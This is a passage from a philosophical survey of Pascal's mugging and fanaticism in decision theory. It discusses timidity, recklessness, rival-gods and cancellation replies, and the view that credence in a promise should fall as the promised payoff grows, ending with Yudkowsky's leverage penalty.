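This view may be reckless, also called fanatical. A reckless person would give up 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of years, and would almost certainly die at once.

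A rule for weighing probabilities against payoffs may be timid. At some point, a person who follows a timid rule will refuse to accept even a slightly lower probability, however much larger the prize. For example, they might have a ticket that gives them some chance of a certain number of years of life, and refuse to exchange it for one that is a thousandth less likely to work but gives a trillion times as many years.

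Or it may be intransitive. Someone with intransitive preferences might think each of the 50,000 tickets better than the one before and still prefer the first to the last. The devil could then charge them a fee to swap the last ticket for the first and begin again.

The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory. If a ranking isn't timid, a bigger prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability, so a chain of improvements leads from a sure gain to a larger gain at any probability, however small. If the ranking is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the start, so the ranking is reckless.

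Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge timidity, which may look like the obvious choice because it only means refusing one of the devil's offers. A machine will save 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket, which has probability 0.1. An engineer offers to modify it so that it saves 10,000, except that it will malfunction one time in 100 and save only 999. That is surely an improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099, and a timid person may have to deny that the final machine is better than the original. Yet each change meant saving one fewer person if the machine malfunctioned and ten times as many if it worked, which was 99 times as likely.

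*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a response to the paradox, recommends doing without formal decision theory when it leads to bad results. This is a reasonable reply to someone who insists on multiplying probabilities by payoffs. It doesn't help much with the trades, because people find them attractive without any theory, and someone who gives up the theory still has to decide which offer to refuse.

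### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Non-fanatics also have a problem with events they can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options. One creates n happy lives with a tiny probability q. The other creates N lives with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q. The second is plainly better. Now suppose a galaxy beyond anyone's reach will contain n happy lives in exactly the cases where the second option succeeds.

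| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Worse option, with galaxy | n | n | 0 |
| Better option, with galaxy | n + N | 0 | 0 |

If we count everyone, the worse option now yields n lives with probability p + q, and the better one yields vastly more lives with the slightly lower probability p. A timid person sometimes refuses this kind of trade. So for some values of n, p and q, a timid person must deny that the better option is better, because of a galaxy that neither option affects.

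Wilkinson's version draws on the Egyptology objection, originally an objection to the theory that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. On that theory, whether it would be good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem. If they think that adding a fixed amount of past happiness to every outcome can change which option is better, the original objection applies to them directly. If they don't, their ranking will still sometimes depend on how uncertain they are about the past. Wide enough uncertainty can make a risky option stochastically dominate a safe one, even when the risky option is no better on its own.

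The risky option might then be better while nobody knows what happened in Egypt, but no better once someone finds out, whatever they find. Wilkinson imagines someone who faces years of excavating the Indus Valley civilisation, about which less is known, to reach a verdict they can already predict. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and thinks it is even stronger than the Egyptian one.

However, the uncertainty has to be enormous. The distributions Wilkinson uses have a scale of at least v/ε. For one sure life against a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance, this means being unsure about the past by something like 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and nobody is that unsure about Egypt. Wilkinson can answer that a sensible way of ranking options shouldn't give strange results even for someone who is, but the objection is then less practical than the mention of archaeology suggests.

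A simpler argument for fanaticism is based on each person's chance of survival. In one example, 1,000 groups of ten people will all die without help. One option picks a group at random and saves it, so ten people certainly live. The other has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving every group and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has the same chance of survival under both. If that makes the options equally good, a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain, and the same chance of saving more than 10,000 is better. With enough groups, the same reasoning works for any probability, however small. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say that it matters how people's fates are linked, and that making sure somebody survives has some value. That seems reasonable to care about, though it doesn't improve any individual's prospects.

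### Trouble with dominance

The arguments from remote places look less secure when the gambles have infinitely many outcomes. The distant galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it is still better after the same distant events are added to both, however uncertain those events are. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

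The proof starts with a St Petersburg game, W, whose prizes are happy lives. Let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome. W dominates both, so by separability a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Now toss an extra coin and arrange the outcomes like this:

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
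|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2W − 1 |
| Y | 2W − 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 2W | 2W |

X still has the right probabilities. It creates one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time, seven lives an eighth of the time, and so on, and Y is its mirror image. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

Russell thinks giving up dominance would be worse than giving up separability, so separability can't be true in general. A fanatic can retreat to a version of separability that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is consistent with dominance and is enough for the argument from distant galaxies. But it is hard to find a reason to believe this version. The original reason for separability was that far-off events have nothing to do with the choice at hand, and that doesn't depend on how many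 outcomes a gamble has. Russell leaves open whether the restricted version is true.

Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley faces a more serious problem. It assumes that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it isn't better before anyone learns the answer. Russell proves that fanatics violate this principle. For any prize, a fanatic will judge some larger prize better even at half the probability, or at a quarter or an eighth. So one can build a list of prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on in which a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is always better than getting the previous prize for certain. A lottery that offers xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n, is then better than every prize it could award. Russell and Isaacs call such lotteries improper.

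Two such lotteries on separate coins cause the same problem as the two St Petersburg tickets. If one has slightly better prizes, it dominates the other, yet once a fanatic learns what it pays, they will prefer to play the other, whatever the amount. So a fanatic, too, can be certain of changing their mind whatever they learn. The proof requires only fanaticism and some mild assumptions about ranking, not expected utilities. Beckstead and Thomas similarly conclude that fanatics must give up at least one of two dominance principles that both seem almost undeniable.

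Fanaticism also brings back Pascal's wager, because it implies that any small chance of an infinite gain is better than any sure finite gain. For some finite prize, the same small chance of winning it is better than the sure gain, and the infinite prize is better than the finite one. Beckstead and Thomas call this result infinity obsession. Fanatics therefore face the difficulties of infinity even if the mugger promises only a finite payoff.

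### Positions in between

These points don't answer the objections to timidity. The philosopher Jacob Barrett, who defends a moderate alternative to fanaticism, argues that some of those objections apply only to the less plausible moderate theories, and that the more general ones are also problems for fanaticism. Russell's results support the second claim, at least for the objection about the Indus Valley.

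A permissive view goes further and rejects the assumption that everyone must rank long shots the same way. On this view, a rational person may refuse long shots beyond some point, or leave undecided how far to accept them. Only the two extremes are ruled out, because each leads to choices that are hard to defend.

Suppose a fanatic faces three lotteries that draw on one list of improving prizes, like Russell's. Green depends on a green coin, while Blue and Blue Plus both depend on a blue coin. For the same run of flips, Blue pays one step further up the list than Green, and Blue Plus pays two steps further. Anyone who takes Blue Plus will see how the blue coin lands and may then exchange the prize for a turn at Green. A fanatic will make the exchange whatever the coin shows. Foreseeing this, the fanatic treats choosing Blue Plus as choosing Green, and so takes Blue, even though Blue is certain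 to pay less than Blue Plus would have paid if kept. A fanatic may answer that nobody should expect to avoid every trap in a game with infinitely many outcomes. That answer isn't unreasonable, but it is odd for rationality to make people worse off for certain.

The opposite extreme has problems even when all payoffs are finite. Someone might always prefer twenty extra years of happy life for certain to any one-in-1,000 shift in probability from one outcome to another. If this person faces 1,000 equally likely cases, each with a very long life, they must count it as an improvement to add twenty years in every case and take 20,000 years away in one, since the sure gain outweighs whatever happens in a single case. The same is true each time the change is repeated with the 20,000 years taken from a different case. After 1,000 rounds, every case has gained and lost 20,000 years, so the person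 has counted all 1,000 changes as improvements but is exactly where they began.

Pascal can refuse the mugger without his preferences forming a cycle, because turning down one long shot for a sure gain doesn't commit him to preferring sure gains in every such comparison. On the permissive view, he may therefore either keep his wallet or hand it over. This freedom may be narrower in practice, since uncertainty about the rest of the world can make some long shots stochastically dominant. The permissive view seems the most defensible position considered so far, but it offers little guidance on whether to pay.

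### Must a fanatic pay the mugger?

A fanatic seems bound to accept the mugger's offer. If Pascal gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, even a cautious fanatic, who values a payoff at the square root of its number of happy days, will give up one happy day for a promise of more than 10³². The mugger can offer that many. The fanatic can still argue that the probability should have fallen as the promise grew, or that refusing might be rewarded just as well. Both replies concern the probabilities, so they are open to fanatics and non-fanatics alike.

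Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, offers a different solution by comparing two strangers who ask for pocket change. One promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. The other is a warlord withholding medicine from millions of children, who promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but unlike a working spell, it wouldn't force anyone to rethink how the world works.

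Kaczmarek first proposes that a rational agent may ignore possibilities that are too far removed from their picture of the actual world. This is a problem when the agent is unsure which picture is right. A physicist might be evenly split between two theories of gravity and have a device in the garage that will destroy the world if one theory is true and do nothing if the other is. Destruction is unremarkable on the first theory and outlandish on the second, so on average it might count as distant enough to ignore, yet it would be mad to switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore revises the test so that a possibility is outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world to which the agent gives a tiny total probability. The agent may ignore such possibilities, but may also pay the mugger.

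The revision brings back a threshold, but applies it to the probabilities of whole models instead of outcomes. A model just above the threshold counts in full and one just below it may count for nothing, which is rather like the sharp break that Wilkinson objects to. The permission to ignore improbable models may also cover more than muggers. Dyson's wager depends on a universe with a structure that ours probably lacks. A donor who gave all such cosmologies a tiny probability could apparently ignore the research and buy bednets, so fanaticism would lose its best-known application.

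Kaczmarek acknowledges that the permission doesn't protect anyone from ordinary lies either, since the warlord may not intend to release the medicine. It only stops a mugger from compensating for an incredible story by enlarging the reward. But some enormous rewards can be at stake without an incredible story. Russell cites an estimate by Bostrom that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives.

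In the philosopher Dylan Balfour's version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger claims that a vast number of people could live if humanity survives, and that an everyday act has a minute chance of affecting whether it does. Each claim is plausible by itself, and together they can commit someone who maximises expected utility to handing over their wallet.

Kaczmarek's permission is little help against this mugger, whose offer doesn't involve magic. But unlike the original mugger, this one can't raise the payoff after hearing the victim's probability, because the size of humanity's future doesn't depend on what the mugger says. This gives fanatics an advantage. Fanaticism requires only that some payoff be large enough, so a sufficiently cautious fanatic could decide that this one isn't.

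## The view that opposite possibilities cancel

Someone can give full weight to a tiny chance of a vast payoff and still refuse the mugger, if refusing brings an equal chance of an equal payoff. The two chances then cancel, and the only remaining difference is the loss of the wallet. The idea began as a reply to Pascal's wager, where the rival payoffs came from other gods.

### Rival gods

Denis Diderot remarked of Pascal's wager in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Later writers added more alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. J. L. Mackie pointed out that the only church offering salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed in 1966 that the alternatives don't have to come from real religions. For every real number x, one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating x to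 any other activity, so there are at least as many possible gods as real numbers.

Diderot's imam does not help unbelievers, because if one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, either faith has infinite expected utility while unbelief has only finite expected utility. Unbelievers need a god who rewards unbelief. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan describes a skeptic-favoring god, who saves people without religious beliefs and annihilates the rest. Hume had already suggested that if a divine being took offence at human follies, only philosophical sceptics would deserve its indulgence. In a simplified version of Duncan's table, adding such a god to Pascal's wager gives each choice one infinite entry.

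| | Pascal's God exists | A god who rewards unbelief exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ |
| Do not believe | f₃ | ∞ | f₄ |

Let p be the probability of Pascal's God and s the probability of the other one. If both are above zero, then

expected utility of believing = (p × ∞) + a finite amount = ∞,

expected utility of not believing = (s × ∞) + a finite amount = ∞.

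The unbeliever only has to admit that the second god might exist. Pascal can hardly object, since he asked only for the same admission about his own God.

Duncan thinks this version of the objection fails, because it makes the sizes of p and s irrelevant. Suppose that an urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins if someone draws the white one. Anyone would choose the first ticket for a prize of a million dollars, and it would be absurd to stop caring which ticket one had because the prize had become infinite. The tie-breaking rule and the finite prize that repair Hájek's coin-toss problem both avoid this, and Duncan prefers an enormous finite prize, H. If W is what unbelief is expected to gain in this life, belief is then the better bet whenever

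p − s > W/H.

Suppose H is 10³⁰ happy days and unbelief gains 30,000 days, a generous estimate equal to about a lifetime. Belief is then the better bet if the probability of Pascal's God exceeds that of the other god by more than 3 × 10⁻²⁶. So the wager now depends on which god is more likely, even if the difference is far too small to notice.

### Breaking the tie

Defenders of the wager have tried to show that Pascal's God is the more likely one. Jeff Jordan appeals to tradition. He argues that generations of inquirers have examined the established religions, whereas a god that a philosopher has just invented has no such backing and is "maximally implausible". In his view, people may leave such gods out of the decision table, just as they ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge.

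Lawrence Pasternack, who also defends the wager, thinks this gives tradition too much credit. Pasternack (2012), in an article also called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, distinguishes people who reason as well as we do from people who also know as much as we do. Aquinas may have been Newton's equal as a thinker, but he didn't know about inertia, which undermines his argument that motion requires a first mover. People also believed for centuries that demons caused disease, so a belief's survival is weak evidence that it is true. Under Jordan's test, the first Christians and the first Muslims would also have had to reject their own religions, which had no tradition behind them yet.

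Tradition does not reliably favour the wager either. Universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, has had Christian supporters since the early Church, and if it is true, belief and unbelief earn the same reward. Saka (2001) also rejects Jordan's test in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Pascal's Wager about God*, describes a form of atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, so filling them with belief in God would prevent their salvation.

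Jordan's comparison with the coin raises another problem. People ignore the chance that a coin will land on its edge because the chance is small and little depends on it. If a small chance may be ignored even when an infinite reward depends on it, an unbeliever can ignore Pascal's God on the same grounds.

William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists favour the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that the simplest god is an absolutely perfect being, because perfection implies all the other attributes that believers traditionally ascribe to God. A god who loves a particular real number needs an extra clause in its description and an explanation of why it loves that number.

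The appeal to simplicity works fairly well against Cargile's gods, but Saka argues that it fails for much the same reasons as the appeal to tradition. Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, also denies that simplicity can settle the choice. Simplicity seems to fail because a god's perfection doesn't determine whom that god would save. A perfect being might prefer honest doubt to belief adopted for a reward, and describing that preference takes no more words than describing the opposite one.

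Pasternack argues that the logic of wagering rules out some of the rivals, though he concedes that it doesn't rule out all of them. Someone calculating the best bet can't sensibly bet on a deceiver who corrupts all calculations, or on a god who forbids wagering, because either choice would undermine the reasoning that led to it. But this argument may rule out fewer rivals than he thinks, because a god can affect the value of a choice even if nobody bets on that god. For example, the unbeliever in the table above gets the reward for unbelief without betting on the god who gives it.

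Paul Bartha proposes a more technical tie-breaker. He lets a person revise the probability of each god repeatedly, according to how well a bet on that god would do, and accepts only probabilities that settle down under this process. In one example from *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, a jealous god saves only its own followers and a very nice god saves everyone. A bet on the jealous god succeeds whichever god exists, so if the two start with equal probabilities, the jealous god's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 6/7, and on towards 1. But with a different pair of gods, one that saves only unbelievers and one that saves unbelievers along with its own followers, a bet on no god does best. Bartha therefore also requires that the result survive the introduction of further gods. The process still raises a god's probability because of the reward it offers. This would be a bad way for Pascal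 to treat the mugger, since he would trust the promise more as it became more generous.

Duncan concludes that nobody can tell which of the two gods is more likely. Scripture slightly supports a god who saves Christians. But Duncan considers it unjust to deny anyone salvation over an innocent belief, so any god who does so is very improbable, and the injustice is worse if the god saves only believers, because the wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence for God. It would be strange for a god to withhold that evidence and then save those who respected its absence, but stranger to save those who believed anyway. These considerations favour different gods, and any difference between the two probabilities is at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Duncan doubts that human judgement is precise enough to detect it.

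That is enough to defeat Pascal's claim that reason requires people to wager for God. But it doesn't show that p and s are equal, and the mugger's victim may need them to be.

### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) applies the many-gods objection to the mugger in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal has tried several ways of making his probabilities fall as the promise grows, and the mugger has answered all of them. A stranger then asks how anyone knows that the mugger's associates, some of whom have gathered in the alley, are all working together. Pascal might refuse, the mugger might leave, and one of the others might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but the mugger's whole case relies on outlandish possibilities having some probability above zero.

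If this possibility is as likely as the mugger's honesty, Pascal's calculation changes as follows:

expected value of paying = 10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days,

expected value of refusing = (10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶) + 1 day = 101 days.

The extra day is the value of the wallet, so Pascal should keep it. He has followed expected utility theory throughout and hasn't ignored any probability just because it was small.

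Hiller and Hasan explain the mugging as a manipulation of Pascal's attention. They call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" for someone who has included it in their calculation. The mugger's offer leads Pascal to include one remote reward for paying, while he still overlooks the equally remote rewards for refusing. Under their rule, a person may set aside a newly salient possibility on realising that an overlooked, symmetrical one cancels its expected value. The person may also set aside a whole series of possibilities that becomes salient at once, if they can match it one to one with an overlooked series of the same kind.

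Pascal first suggests that every event that would overturn the laws of nature has the same minimal probability, whatever he does. The mugger objects that two independent miracles together are less likely than either alone. The stranger then proposes that paying makes some bizarre outcomes more likely and refusing makes others more likely, and that each outcome in the first set has a partner in the second with the same probability and value. For example, if Pascal hands over his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might grow wings and land in his own. For all anyone can tell, these two chances are equal.

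Ordinary small risks still count because no equally likely opposite possibility cancels them. In the dialogue, Pascal drives a car and accepts that the emissions from one trip have a slight chance of making the world worse. They have a smaller chance of making it better, which offsets only part of the expected harm, so he has a reason not to drive for fun.

The mugger tries to turn this against him with the risk of a physical attack. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any moment in the next few seconds, but each quadrillionth of a second has a negligible chance of containing the blow. The mugger asks whether Pascal should ignore every one of these chances, and therefore the whole attack. The stranger replies that each chance is lower if Pascal moves away. Suppose the chance of an attack during a given second is one in 100 if he stays and one in 1,000 if he steps back. Spread evenly, that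 is 10⁻¹⁷ for each quadrillionth of a second if he stays and 10⁻¹⁸ if he steps back. Both figures are smaller than the probability he gave to the mugger's promise. But the chance of an attack is ten times higher in every quadrillionth if he stays, so the possibilities don't cancel and he should step back.

This is an advantage over a rule that ignores all probabilities below some threshold, which would let us ignore a danger once it was divided into small enough pieces. Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that the cancellation answer works against Balfour's mugger, who appeals to the future of humanity, only if the ways paying could affect that future have equally likely opposites. They believe that at least some of them do. But even modest evidence that a donation reduces the risk of extinction makes it much harder to find an equal chance that keeping the money would reduce it just as much.

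The stranger concedes that the total value of one set of bizarre outcomes has to equal the total value of the other, and that "if not, then maybe he should take your offer".

### The exact-balance objection

Yudkowsky thought cancellation worked against Pascal's original wager, because infinities are "featureless and blank" and all the same size, so an infinite reward from one god can offset an infinite reward from another. But he objected in *Pascal's Mugging* that with finite stakes, any difference in likelihood still matters.

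The difference can be very small. Suppose the mugger offers 10³⁰ happy days, and the chance of receiving them is almost the same whether Pascal pays or refuses.

| | Chance of the reward | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.0001 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0001 × 10¹⁴ |
| Refuse | 1.0000 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0000 × 10¹⁴ |
| Difference | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The two chances agree to within one part in 10,000, more closely than anyone could hope to estimate them. Yet the difference of 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10 billion days, or about 27 million years, while the wallet is worth one day. The wallet's value would determine the choice only if the chances agreed to within 10⁻³⁰, or one part in 100 trillion. If the mugger raised the offer to 10⁴⁰ days, they would have to agree ten billion times more closely.

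Yudkowsky returned to the objection in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars. The objection is that the mugger could just as easily kill 3↑↑↑3 people after taking the money. Yudkowsky answers that "there's no way that things would balance out exactly in practice" unless some mathematical principle required them to. The two probabilities would have to match to about as many decimal places as 3↑↑↑3 has digits, which is itself roughly a tower of 3s only one level shorter than 3↑↑↑3.

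He adds that a perfect balance beforehand wouldn't be enough. Suppose saving and killing were equally probable to that many decimal places before the mugger spoke. For the balance to survive the mugger saying "save", that remark would have to be exactly as likely from someone who was going to save the people as from someone who was going to kill them. If the likelihood ratio differs from 1 at any decimal place that matters, the balance is gone. The offer may also make it less likely that the mugger has any powers at all, but that lowers both probabilities without making them equal.

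The difference therefore decides whether Pascal should pay, and the value of his wallet is irrelevant. It could just as well favour refusing, if muggers with real powers tended to despise people who gave in to them. A difference of this kind would also decide every other choice that had the slightest connection with such a being, including whether to answer the mugger politely.

Matching a whole series of possibilities makes the demand stricter. Suppose that paying offers a series of rewards like those of the St Petersburg game, each adding one unit of expected utility. If refusing offers exactly the same series, every reward has its partner and nothing is left over, which is a real strength of Hiller and Hasan's method. But if every reward is more probable on one side by one part in a trillion, the leftovers add up to

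10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹² + … = ∞.

### Whether equal ignorance is enough

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that the balance can be exact without anyone having measured it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has no more reason to expect heads than tails. They can give each a probability of exactly 1/2, on the principle that evidence that doesn't favour either side should leave the two equally probable. Hiller and Hasan seem to have something like this in mind. Their stranger allows that some of the bizarre outcomes may in fact be likelier than others, but insists that Pascal has no reason to favour either set. They also cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that his actions improve or worsen his prospects with extremely unlikely deities, taken as a group.

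An early comment under *Pascal's Mugging* gives an example. If our world is a simulation, its operators might have programmed it so strangely that typing QWERTYUIOP causes vast suffering outside it. Typing those letters might equally well prevent vast suffering. Nothing connects the typing with one result more than the other, so nobody needs to worry about it.

The principle of indifference is hard to apply because one has to divide the possibilities in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket, which will either win or not win but shouldn't be assigned an even chance of winning. For rewards from other dimensions, it isn't obvious how to divide the possibilities.

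An agent that uses the complexity prior can't appeal to ignorance either, because it has to assign probabilities to the opposite possibilities according to the lengths of their programs. The two balance exactly if the shortest programs for "typing this saves everyone" and "typing this kills everyone" are equally long, but if one program is a single bit longer, that possibility is half as probable and the imbalance in expected value is enormous.

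The more serious problem is that the mugger has promised a reward for paying. In the typing case, swapping "type" and "don't type" throughout the description leaves the evidence unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Swapping "pay" and "refuse" in the alley changes the evidence, because nobody has promised a reward for refusing. Another comment under the 2007 post notes that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others replied that a being from outside the Matrix may not behave like people. That is a fair reason to think the promise is very weak evidence, but not to think it has zero weight to within one part in 100 trillion. The principle is therefore more plausible for a predictor whom nobody has met, where neither Omega nor the opposite predictor Nomega has said anything.

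The other reply is that people's probabilities are too vague to differ by as little as 10⁻²⁰. On this view, a person's state of belief is better represented by a range than by a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes an argument by Hájek that the wager fails if the range for God's existence includes zero, and a reply by Susanna Rinard that a rational person's range must lie entirely above zero. Rinard's requirement does not rule out this use of vagueness, because two probabilities can both be positive while the range for the difference between them includes zero.

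Suppose the difference between Pascal's chances if he pays and if he refuses could be anything from −10⁻²⁰ to +10⁻²⁰. Multiplied by 10³⁰ days, this means paying could be worth anywhere from 10 billion days less than refusing to 10 billion days more. The large payoff multiplies the vagueness as much as it multiplies the difference. The wallet is worth one day, which barely shifts this range and so can't settle the choice.

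What Pascal should do next depends on how one chooses with ranges. If either option is acceptable whenever the range includes both gains and losses, he may keep his wallet, but he may also hand it over. If buying bread or a bus ticket had an equally vague chance of pleasing someone from the Seventh Dimension, the same rule would apply to those choices and would permit almost anything. To conclude that he should keep the wallet, Pascal needs a further rule that differences nobody can detect shouldn't count and that the considerations one can assess should decide. This seems a sensible way to live, but it is no longer cancellation, since it ignores a difference that may be worth millions of years because nobody can tell which option the difference favors.

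Yudkowsky thought the problem was the size of the probabilities, and that balancing opposite possibilities could not solve it. If the chance of affecting 3↑↑↑3 people is much greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑3, almost any imbalance will outweigh everything else. If the chance is no greater than that, even a complete imbalance is worth at most one life in expectation.

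## The view that probability must fall as the promised payoff grows

On this view, Pascal's mistake was to tell the mugger that his chance of being paid was one in 10 quadrillion, whatever the mugger promised. He should have given larger promises lower probabilities. Pascal had already done this when the promises were of money, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger did not object. Baumann considers a probability that stays the same for every promise "extremely implausible".

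Baumann compares the mugging with a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since m × 1/n exceeds 1 exactly when m exceeds n. Pascal agreed to go first when he gave a probability of 1/n to cover every future promise.

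In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern Branwen tries to prove that nobody could give such a probability. Branwen notes that the mugger might be a robot running any computer program, so asking what fraction of such muggers would deliver is like asking what fraction of programs ever halt, a number that no program can compute. But one can approximate that fraction from below by running programs and counting those that halt, and the mugger needs only a lower limit. Baumann's simpler point, that bigger promises are harder to believe, is more useful.

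### How fast the probability has to fall

The probability must fall by more than a little. Suppose Pascal gives a promise of one day a probability of one in 1,000. His confidence might shrink in at least three ways as the promise grows to x days.

| Days promised | Expected days if probability falls as 1/√x | If it falls as 1/x | If it falls as 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
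| 10⁶ | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 10⁻²¹ |

Suppose the wallet is worth one day, and a promise of one day has a one in a thousand chance of being kept. If the probability falls as 1/√x, where x is the number of days promised, any promise above a million days is worth more than the wallet. If it falls as 1/x, every promise is worth a thousandth of a day, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. If it falls faster than 1/x, large promises are worth less than small ones.

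Branwen prefers that the probability fall exactly in proportion to the promised payoff, because a mugger could exploit a steeper fall by splitting the deal. Instead of asking for 20 dollars once, the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times, each time promising a two-thousandth of the original reward. Smaller promises are more credible, so the victim might accept all the penny deals after refusing the large one, although the totals are the same.

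However, a proportional fall has the same problem. It gives every offer the same expected value, say one dollar. The victim won't pay 20 dollars for that, but will pay a penny for it 2,000 times. A better response is to judge the 2,000 deals as one, since a mugger who would break one of these promises would presumably break them all. This also removes the objection to a steeper fall.

A stricter requirement applies to someone who counts every possible payoff, including ones that nobody has promised. If the possible prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and each has a probability in proportion to 1 divided by its size, the sum is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. If every whole number of days is a separate possibility, even probabilities in proportion to 1/n² fall too slowly, because the products of probability and prize are then in proportion to

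1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows without limit. Probabilities in proportion to 1/n³ are small enough, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. An agent with unbounded utility and a complexity prior can't meet this requirement, because, as de Blanc proved, some payoffs always outgrow the fall in probability.

### Changing the formula

Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal try this strategy before the stranger proposes that there may be many muggers. Pascal refuses to name a single probability, so the mugger asks for a formula covering every number of days. Pascal thinks he has about a one in a billion chance of getting even one day of bliss, and suggests

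probability of receiving x promised days = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

At these odds, no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. Pascal doesn't know what the mugger will promise, so he guesses that a promise of n days has probability 1/2ⁿ. The expected value of handing over his wallet is then the sum, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

1/2ⁿ × n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

This comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ days, or less than a thousandth of a second. (The paper prints 10⁻⁹.)

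The mugger then introduces a boss. If the mugger promises n days, 2ⁿ colleagues will silently promise n days each, and each is supposedly as likely to deliver as the mugger. The factor 2ⁿ cancels the 1/2ⁿ, which leaves terms of n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)). These terms rise toward one millionth, so their sum over all n is infinite. Pascal finds the story about the colleagues absurd and divides the total by 10¹⁸, but the result is still infinite.

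Pascal therefore replaces x with 2ˣ in the formula. With all the colleagues included, and after a further division by 10¹⁶, the sum is now about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ days (the paper prints 10⁻²⁵). The mugger calls the change ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

He concludes that he has four options, each with a problem. If his probability never falls below some fixed number above zero, the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it. If the probability falls only as fast as the rewards grow, the mugger can set up something like a St Petersburg game. If he switches to a steeper formula whenever the mugger improves the offer, the change is ad hoc. And if he refuses to give any formula, he will have to explain why he can give probabilities for anything else.

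The charge that Pascal is being ad hoc seems too harsh, because he could have kept his first formula. The colleagues promise a total of 2ˣ × x days. If large promises are hard to believe, he should have applied the formula to this total, and the offer would then have been worth less than a millionth of a day. The formula he replaced it with is worse, because once the mugger names a definite x, paying is worth about x/10²² days, so Pascal would hand over his wallet if each colleague promised 10²⁴ days. But he still needs a reason to use the first formula beyond wanting to refuse.

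### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in an October 2007 comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. He thought it more promising to assume that the suffering of enormous numbers of people has little to do with what a random person claims to be able to bring about than to give a low prior to worlds with such suffering, as others had proposed. There may well be worlds with 3↑↑↑3 people, but very few of those people can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others.

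*Pascal’s Muggle* turns this into a counting argument. Suppose that a world contains N people, and that each person's fate is in the hands of at most 100 others. There are then at most 100 × N pairs consisting of someone who decides and someone whose fate they decide. Anyone who controls the fates of X people uses up X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × N/X such controllers. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most

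(100 × N/X) ÷ N = 100/X.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in probability a leverage penalty. The probability falls in proportion to the number of people affected, and the penalty applies to any finite population. It also gives Pascal a reason for his formula that is independent of whether he wants to keep his wallet, because the penalty depends on how many positions of influence a world can contain.

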